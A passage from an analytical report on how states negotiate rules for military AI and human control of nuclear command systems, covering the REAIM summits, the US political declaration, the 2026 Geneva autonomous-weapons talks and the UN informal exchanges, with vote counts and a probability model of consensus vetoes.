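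The timing suggests that the conference influenced these measures, but each has a domestic history. British veterans have campaigned for decades, and the French compensation law dates from 2010. In October 2025 both governments also voted against a UN text on help for test victims, with France arguing that it already met its responsibilities under its own law. They may have wanted to show that they could look after victims without the treaty, which would still be a form of influence. This explanation would be more convincing if a British or French official had cited the conference as a reason. Compensating victims of past tests is also very different from accepting rules for command posts, where a government would have to give up a military option and outsiders could not see whether it had.

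The record therefore mostly supports the claim that nuclear-armed states change their practice only under rules they helped to write. Non-nuclear states have influenced what some nuclear-armed states say, with India the best example, but they have not visibly changed how any of them runs its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Because these systems are secret, the lack of visible change is only weak evidence that nothing changed. A government that had quietly added an officer to its warning process would have little reason to credit a resolution it had refused to support.

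Changes in governments' positions should be easy to track from the 2026 session onwards, because the agenda item requires the same governments to respond again to nearly the same request. India's vote would be particularly informative. If sponsors supplied the definitions and the paragraph on benefits that India asked for and it still abstained, its stated reasons were probably not the real ones. A vote in favour would make India the first nuclear-armed state to support a rule on NC3 drafted by non-nuclear states.

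## The military AI summits and the United States declaration: rules for those willing to sign

Some governments have avoided votes and vetoes by circulating a text and letting each state decide whether to endorse it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three such texts since 2023, and the United States has published two versions of its own declaration. All five deal with military AI in general, and none is binding. Two of them, the first American version and the 2024 summit text, include a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

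### How a summit works

The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Any state may attend except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

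People outside government play a large part in the discussions. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* reports that the first summit drew about 2,000 people from 100 countries. The Dutch government says companies, universities, campaign groups and international organisations could propose sessions, and companies could show their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub".

Participants from outside government have much less control over the outcome text. The host governments lead the work on it, with advice from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026). The plan for A Coruña was for ministers to finalise the text on the second day while everyone else attended other sessions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Scientists and companies can press for changes beforehand, but governments settle the wording.

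Governments are also the only endorsers that the hosts count. REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023) invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, while its *Blueprint for Action* (2024) invites states to "join" and others to "support and associate". Neither text explains why the hosts treat governments differently, but the likely reason is that only a government can carry out many of the commitments, such as reviewing whether a new weapon is legal or training the soldiers who will use it.

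### Three summits, three texts

The *Call to Action* places few demands on governments. They acknowledge that AI may be unreliable or cause unintended escalation, promise to work to keep humans responsible, and invite one another to write national policies. Experts complained at the time that the document did not address problems such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

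Both the United States and China endorsed it. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. The Dutch foreign minister said in his closing speech that more than 60 states had endorsed it. Saalman lists China as endorsing neither of the first two texts, but accounts from the time agree that China endorsed this one.

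Governments went further in Seoul, where they acknowledged that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", committed to more talks on testing and oversight, and added the sentence on nuclear weapons. Sixty-one of the 96 states represented, including the United States, endorsed the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

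China did not endorse the Seoul text, and Just Security gives the nuclear sentence as the main reason. Two months later, China accepted the narrower Lima sentence, which suggests that the problem may have been the breadth of the Seoul wording.

The third text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical. It asks states to keep audit trails, test systems for defined uses, review the legality of new weapons and train operators before a system enters service. It also asks them to consider ways of communicating in a crisis. It hedges many of these requests with "consider", "encourage" or "as appropriate".

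The text is weaker on human control. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) that the government had stressed human responsibility and control "at all times". But the text refers only to human judgement and involvement, and lets the degree of involvement depend on the circumstances.

Only 35 of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit endorsed its declaration on the day, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* now lists 45 endorsers. As a share of the states present, initial support fell from roughly 70 per cent in The Hague to 64 per cent in Seoul and 41 per cent in A Coruña. Counting the later endorsers would raise the A Coruña figure to 53 per cent if they all attended.

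### Why support fell in 2026

Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for making some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their relations with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. American policy had changed by October 2025, when the United States (2025) told the UN that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

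The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

Spain's list gives some support to these explanations. It omits Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, although all four co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. These countries border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had reason to worry about limits on their forces and friction with Washington. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

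RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the summit lost momentum when it was delayed from 2025 to 2026. It rejects the idea that a parallel UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both the summit and the UN process. But a country with few diplomats might still prefer to send them to the UN.

China's reasons are less clear. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by a Beijing Daily reporter, who wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would entrench Western technological dominance. China's official account of the summit stressed the role of the UN. But China also recommended working through the UN in 2023 and still endorsed that year's text, so a preference for the UN cannot be the whole explanation.

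### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), the first version mostly restated American policy. No other state publicly endorsed that version, which included the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

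The United States then negotiated changes with other governments. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed a revised version, according to Steene and Jenks's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The total reached 54 by March 2024 and close to 60 by October, but China was not among them.

The revised declaration has ten measures, including senior officials' oversight of AI uses with serious consequences, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Depp notes that some edits strengthened the text. Developers' methods now had to be transparent to a state's own defence staff as well as open to audit, and the revision added a warning about automation bias. Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks stress that it does not require states to give access to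 anyone outside their defence establishments.

The declaration no longer contained the nuclear sentence, but its general measures may still apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Steene and Jenks interpret "military AI capabilities" to include software that merges surveillance data or advises leaders. Under that interpretation, an American program that classifies missile warnings would need testing and senior oversight, but the declaration would not require an officer to check each warning.

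In March 2024, 161 people from 60 countries met in the United States to plan working groups on these measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after the Trump administration took office in 2025. A single government had started it quickly and could suspend it just as easily. The summits, which different countries hosted, continued without American leadership.

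### What happened to the nuclear sentence

The table follows the sentence from the three Western powers' 2022 paper through the later texts.

| Text | Human control of nuclear weapons | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Absent | 57 to more than 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| First American declaration, February 2023 | The 2022 wording, addressed to all states | None besides the United States | Author | Did not endorse |
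| Revised American declaration, November 2023 | Absent | 32 at first, later close to 60 | Author | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 | The 2022 wording, plus a clause on a world without nuclear weapons | 61, or 63 by a later count | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Absent | 35 at first, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Depp says the sentence was deleted in 2023 because many of the states joining the American declaration thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. This is one researcher's account, but it fits the worry that some non-nuclear states later expressed about resolution 80/23. It also fits the fact that Austria, a party to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, agreed to help lead a working group after the sentence was deleted.

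The Seoul text restored the sentence and added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This phrase appears to answer the 2023 objection, because it lets a government demand human control without accepting nuclear weapons as permanent. The drafters have not publicly confirmed that this was their purpose.

The deletion in 2026 is harder to explain. GC REAIM, the expert commission that the Dutch government launched, had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. *Pathways to Action* takes note of the commission's report but does not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS infers that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

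That inference fits China better than the others. France, Britain and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text, which included the sentence, and also endorsed the A Coruña text after it was removed. The United States had also endorsed the Seoul text, and had repeated the 2022 promise only four months before A Coruña. The organisers may instead have cut the sentence in an unsuccessful attempt to win China back.

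The commission's experience counts against the claim that outsiders add substance. RSIS finds two of the commission's five core recommendations in the text, on following law and ethics and on keeping humans responsible. Two of the three missing recommendations were for a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Governments accepted the advice closest to what they had already agreed and left out the parts that would have created new duties or institutions.

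### Whether weaker wording won more support

Deleting the nuclear sentence from the American declaration was probably not the only way to gain broad support, since the Seoul text later included the sentence and won about 60 endorsements. The American declaration had no other endorsers until the sentence was removed, after which dozens of governments joined. But the United States also spent the months in between negotiating with other governments, which might have attracted many of them even if the sentence had stayed.

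The usual trade-off between breadth and depth also depends on the reluctant states having to follow the rule. The non-nuclear states that disliked the sentence in 2023 had no nuclear forces to apply it to, and an extra clause could meet their objection without weakening the rule. China's refusal in Seoul fits the usual pattern better, because China would have had to apply the sentence to its own forces.

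The text at the 2026 A Coruña summit drew less support than before, even though dropping the nuclear sentence should have made it easier to endorse. Afina's account suggests that the more detailed practical measures put some states off. Changes in American policy could also explain much of the fall, so the summit does not show how much the wording mattered.

The declaration's history mostly supports the claim that latecomers will join a finished text only if they gain influence or some other benefit. No state joined the version that the United States wrote alone, and 32 endorsed one that others had helped to change. More than 20 states later joined without changing the text further, but they gained a place in the working groups, and Horowitz and Kahn mention that the process also helped states build expertise.

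### Contact with companies and Russia's objection

One argument for the summits is their speed. They produced three texts in three years, and no government could delay one indefinitely. They also bring diplomats together with people who build and use military AI. Horowitz and Kahn call REAIM a bridge between UN talks, which often focus on restrictions, and armed forces that are already adopting the technology.

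Contact with companies has produced voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI, which UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched at A Coruña. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as collaborators. Industry representatives also discussed risks and gaps in testing at a closed meeting. The guidelines could help a defence ministry decide what to demand from a supplier. But no firm has to follow them, and firms that sell to armed forces have an interest in keeping the standards manageable.

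Russia made a different complaint at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, calling the REAIM process "destructive" and accusing a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others, according to Just Security. "Imposing" is an exaggeration, since the texts are voluntary and China has twice declined to endorse one. The charge of narrowness is more serious, because 31 of the 45 states on Spain's list are European, counting Armenia, Georgia, Cyprus and Turkey, and only four are African.

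Leaving Russia out also has a practical drawback, given the size of its nuclear arsenal. The organisers did not need to exclude Russia to protect their text. China attended the Seoul summit and disliked the sentence on nuclear weapons but, unlike Russia at the 2026 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had no power to remove it. This is further evidence that the power to block matters more than the number of participants.

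According to Just Security, the organisers would probably reply that the summits bring different sectors together and would complement a universal UN process. This reply has some merit, because the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly after the Seoul summit, and China voted for their 2025 resolution. The Seoul organisers also said they wanted no single nation to dominate the discussions, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. The reply is less convincing in the case of Russia, which could vote on the resolution but had no chance to comment on the summit texts as a participant.

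Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, TechArena (2026) reports. It will be the first in Africa, though Kenya has already hosted regional consultations linked to the series. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice and building countries' capacity to do so (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*).

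If the Nairobi summit produces another text, its drafters will have to decide whether to restore the nuclear sentence. The Seoul wording would be a natural starting point, since Kenya co-hosted that summit and about 60 states have already accepted it. Restoring the sentence might make China harder to win back, but China did not endorse the A Coruña text even though it left the sentence out.

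## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons: every state can block

Any state taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons can stop the others from adopting a text, which no government could do at the military AI summits. The talks concern weapons that find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. They are the longest-running attempt to draft rules on military AI by consensus, though they do not cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue until 2028.

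### Who is in the room

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the limits on weapons are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join. The convention's 128 parties include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel are therefore parties, although they are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

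The parties created an expert group on autonomous weapons at their 2016 review conference. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) describes the group as "open-ended", meaning that any party may take part. Most of the experts who speak for governments are diplomats and military lawyers. Since 2023 the group's task has been to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called that text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

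Campaigners, scientists, the Red Cross and the European Union attend as observers. They can speak and circulate papers but do not take part in decisions.

### September: the text shrinks

The expert group held its final session under the 2023 mandate in early September 2026. The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats had heavily rewritten the text in the last 15 hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, lists the main deletions: a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, a duty to take ethics into account, and human review before an attack on a target that AI had selected.

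The two governments reportedly brought about ten legal experts each, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and the smaller teams struggled to keep up with the edits. The cameras were off, and the campaigners had been told to leave. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the newspaper relied on three anonymous sources and on documents it had reviewed. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. The evidence for the deletions is therefore stronger than the evidence for who pushed for each one.

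The American role is odd because the Pentagon's own 2023 policy contains similar safeguards. The United States was revising that policy at the time and may have wanted to stay free to change it. It may also have been willing to follow such rules but unwilling to make them an obligation to other governments. Russia seems to have acted much the same way at the NPT conference in May.

Supporters of a treaty accepted the weakened report anyway. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made, but thought it was still enough to start negotiations.

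### October: two proposals and a vote

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November review conference open negotiations on a binding protocol, with the expert group meeting for 25 days in 2027 and producing a draft that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, a coalition of 50 states including France, Germany and Italy called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower version with 15 days of talks in both 2027 and 2028.

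On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Supporters could expect less backing in Geneva, because at least 35 of those countries do not belong to the convention. Midway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

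Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, with each government imposing its own controls. Israel also opposed binding rules. Britain did not join the 50 states and had earlier argued that existing law was enough.

The nuclear-armed states were divided. France wanted a negotiating mandate, and Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. Yet a year earlier, France had voted with Russia and the United States against the resolution on AI in NC3, and Pakistan had abstained. A government's willingness to accept limits on AI in conventional weapons seems to be a poor predictor of what it will accept for nuclear ones.

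### November: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A dispute over observers' speaking rights nearly kept the conference from discussing weapons. The European Union has spoken at these meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day and to let any party end that slot by complaining that a speaker had been political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), and the United States also objected. Two smaller meetings under the convention had ended the week before without adopting an agenda.

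The review conference, which opened on 16 November, never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that states held the whole week's discussions informally (Deen, 2026). Under consensus, a single state can also hold up a conference over whether outsiders may speak, even if they would have no vote.

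The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Its author works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. The table tracks the wording.

| When | What states would do | What would result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A binding protocol, drafted by 2028 |
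| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Overnight | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument |

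Delegates accepted the last version shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The group had been drafting "elements" of an instrument and may now draft the instrument itself, which is a small step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

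Russia reportedly made the last objections, and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States might also have rejected the stronger text. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet while another blocks it, so nobody outside the room can be sure how many states would have refused.

### The arithmetic of 128 vetoes

Suppose each of the 128 parties decides independently whether to accept a text, and accepts it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them accept it is then *p*¹²⁸.

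| Chance that each state accepts | Chance that all 128 accept |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 99% | 28% |
| 99.5% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 88% |

A text that each government is 99 per cent likely to accept would therefore fail almost three times in four. This looks like a strong argument against admitting many states to any forum that decides by consensus.

But objections are not independent, and some states are more likely to object than others. Most parties have no advanced autonomous weapons to protect. Suppose instead that 125 of them are certain to accept a text, and that the United States, Russia and Israel each have a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. If those three decide independently, consensus succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always decide alike, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The average chance of acceptance across all the states is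 about 98 per cent, and putting that average into the original formula gives 12 per cent, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

In this version, the number of parties hardly matters. Adding fifty willing states would not change the chance of agreement, but winning over one of the three reluctant states would raise it from 3 per cent to 9 if the three decide independently. In practice, their decisions affect one another. Being the only government to object is embarrassing, so an American yes might make a Russian yes somewhat more likely, though Russia has shown this year that it can tolerate a good deal of embarrassment.

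The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but drafters can keep cutting it until nobody objects. That is why consensus often produces a weak agreement when the formula predicts none. The November wording moved towards what the least willing state would accept, just as the five states in the earlier example ended up with a rule of strictness 2. Cutting does not help when the objection is about something else, such as the European Union's speaking time or, at the NPT conference, Iran.

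This supports the claim that the power to block weakens a text more than the number of participants does. The rolling text contained safeguards until two delegations removed them. The contrast with the General Assembly's 163 votes is weaker evidence than it looks, because that resolution is not binding.

### What consensus buys

Defenders of the rule say it keeps the military powers at the table. Governments can attend without fear of being outvoted, and their consent means more. Brazil, one of the seven states that wanted a treaty, was urging compromise by the final Friday. Its ambassador said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

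Landmines provide the best evidence for this view. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but they are bound by the convention's 1996 protocol on mines, which states negotiated by consensus. The protocol is much weaker than the treaty. It permits anti-personnel mines, but requires them to be detectable and requires most of those outside marked and guarded areas to destroy or disable themselves.

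In 1995 the convention's members also agreed to an outright ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. But armies could easily do without such lasers, while autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon, and drones with some autonomy are already in combat use in Ukraine.

These successes are old. The convention has not passed a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Its members adopted a fifth protocol in 2003, but it mostly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus there has shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which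 action is impossible". A state can then gain influence simply by withholding its agreement.

Requiring consensus does seem to improve attendance. The United States and Russia sent large teams to Geneva, whereas no nuclear-armed state attended the 2017 ban-treaty negotiations, where a majority could decide. But attendance is worth having only if it sometimes leads to a rule, and twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced one.

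### Taking the text elsewhere: the test ban of 1996

States that cannot get past a veto can move to a forum that decides by vote. They did this with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996, with help from government scientists who had spent two decades designing ways to detect tests. In August 1996 India used the Conference's consensus rule to block the finished text. India objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no deadline for disarmament, and that the treaty could not take effect unless India joined.

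Australia took the same text to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

The vote adopted the treaty's text over India's objection, but India could still block the treaty by refusing to join. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, so each of them has a veto. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only 64 per cent. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, twenty months after the vote, and Pakistan followed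 within weeks.

The move was still worthwhile. It produced an agreed text and a monitoring network that can detect even small underground explosions. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea announced any nuclear tests. The treaty does not fully explain that restraint, because the five nuclear-weapon states had each stopped testing before the Assembly voted.

Several people now want a similar alternative to the Geneva talks for autonomous weapons. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged governments to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and others favour a new process at the UN. Rauf thinks the choice of forum will depend on what the expert group achieves by 2028, and on whether the states that want a treaty are willing to change forums if it fails.

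They would start from a weaker position than Australia did. In 1996 the text was complete, all five nuclear-weapon states supported it, and only one prominent state objected. The rolling text is unfinished and has lost some of its main safeguards, and the objectors include two of the largest military powers. A vote could give the majority the treaty it wants, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

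A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons might be closer to the 1996 case. By most accounts, Russia alone opposed it at the NPT conference. If the other four nuclear-weapon states voted for a shared text in the General Assembly, Russia could be as isolated as India was in 1996. But none of the four voted for the Assembly's first attempt, and a text they would support might be no broader than the Lima sentence.

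## The United Nations exchanges on military AI: open to states, scientists and companies

In June 2026 the UN held a meeting on military AI, including its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The General Assembly had called the meeting in resolution 80/58 and opened it to scientists, campaign groups and companies as well as governments. The meeting had no text to adopt, so no state could block one. The United States did not attend.

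### A mandate to exchange views

The Netherlands and South Korea, which also launched the military AI summits, wrote the resolution. It built on the two countries' first resolution, from December 2024, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI. The report summarises governments' submissions. An annex contains the views of the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

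The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China and India voted in favour, although both had abstained on Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. They may have found this one easier to accept because it says less about human control. Egypt and Mexico complained that it was weak on this point but voted for it.

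The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association. The main addition in 2025 was the Geneva meeting, but the American delegate attributed the change of vote to a change of policy. The Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", the delegate said, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Geneva meeting was a three-day conversation, far short of control, but the delegate worried that it would start the UN on a path towards a "global governance regime". The United States was still willing to discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

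Paragraph 10 opened the meeting to the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, academia and civil society, including scientists, technologists and industry. The First Committee voted on this paragraph separately and kept it by 143 votes to 4, with 7 abstentions. The paragraph calling the meeting passed by 148 to 3, with 6 abstentions, so a few governments apparently wanted the meeting but with less open participation. Russia opposed both paragraphs. It called the participation of non-governmental groups counterproductive and said states could hold the same discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. The UN Secretariat's estimates for the Geneva meeting total $77,600, which is too little to be a convincing reason to vote no.

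The sponsors had already made the format as unthreatening as they could. Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026), by Cheyenne Ong of Singapore's Ministry of Defence, describes the negotiations. One suggestion was a series of webinars. Some delegations wanted confirmation that the meeting would not prejudice their future positions, and one wanted it to have no official status. The sponsors settled on "informal exchanges", a phrase vague enough for almost everyone to accept. In the last days of the negotiations, several delegations were still telling the major powers that the plan was modest. Russia and the United States voted against it anyway, as they had against Mexico's softened resolution.

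### Three days in June

The meeting ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 in Geneva. The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2026) lists 13 sessions, starting with definitions, then covering each stage in the life of a military AI system, and ending with possible next steps. Eighteen experts were due to introduce the thematic sessions. Most came from universities, research institutes and non-profit groups, including Tsinghua University in Beijing and a Russian foreign ministry academy. Three worked for technology or defence companies: Microsoft, the Turkish firm HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge.

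Only one of the 18, a Kenyan, worked for a defence ministry. Ong had argued just before the meeting that governments should send defence officials as well as diplomats and lawyers, because only the people who own and use these systems can credibly say what they will and won't do with them. Some delegations may have brought such officials, but few of the invited speakers could have filled that role.

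Speaking time was also limited. Each delegation had three minutes for general remarks in a two-hour opening session, enough for at most 40 full statements even without the official speeches. Hearing all 193 UN members for three minutes each would have taken more than nine and a half of the meeting's eighteen hours.

Nuclear weapons shared a 90-minute session with cyber operations, biology and chemistry, though delegates could also raise them in other sessions. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional war. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many insisted that people, not machines, must decide on nuclear use. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, wanted "all relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament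 Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). None of these statements went beyond what governments had already said elsewhere.

India's ambassador said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. This is almost word for word a line in the 2024 Seoul summit text, which India did not endorse. India may have arrived at the phrase independently, but the similarity suggests that language travels between forums. A government can evidently accept an idea without endorsing the document that contains it.

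Participants also proposed ways to address the risks, ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The only consensus was that the participants should talk again.

The Assembly had asked UNODA for a "written factual summary" of the meeting for the First Committee in the autumn. Such a summary can record that a proposal had support, but it does not commit any government to it. Even so, Russia had complained in advance that nobody had settled the summary's status or how states would approve it. It later asked for its own proposals to be "fully taken into account" in the summary.

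### The three largest military powers

Klare mentions the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran in early 2026, as an example of the technology under discussion. No American official was present to explain how people check its output. Israel did not take an active part either, and nor did most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces, though companies were formally allowed to participate fully, according to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. They add that the official sessions paid little attention to companies, although companies provide much of the hardware, cloud computing and underlying models.

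Russia attended and submitted a working paper. The Russian Federation (2026) did not object to a dialogue in principle, but wanted it to be among governments and to work by consensus, with outsiders confined to an "advisory and depoliticized" role. It proposed holding the dialogue in the Disarmament Commission and the existing expert group on autonomous weapons. Just Security suggests that Russia may have proposed the Commission in bad faith. The United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda earlier in the year, and the Commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. The Commission also decides by consensus, so either country could block its work.

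The Russian paper rejected ethics as a basis for restrictions and called "reliability" too subjective a concept to discuss, although it listed greater reliability among the ways to maintain human control. Three months later, the passages on ethics and on reliable operation were deleted from the text in the autonomous weapons talks. The overlap makes the Washington Post's anonymously sourced account of Russia's part in the deletions more believable.

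China supported a new UN process and accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. It asked for a "consensus-based" framework with universal participation. If that means any state could block a decision, China's position is closer to Russia's than their votes on the resolution suggest.

Most states wanted a new process too, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which usually meets for several years. Several of them thought it should focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, instead of covering all of military AI.

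### What the international organisations do

UNODA, part of the UN Secretariat, was one of three organisations with supporting roles in June. It invited governments, organised the meeting and was responsible for summarising it. Joris and her colleagues think that holding the meeting under a disarmament office, with mostly specialists in the law of war as invited speakers, helped to marginalise human rights law. But the United States, Russia and India had all objected to the resolution's references to human rights law, so a different organiser might not have made much difference.

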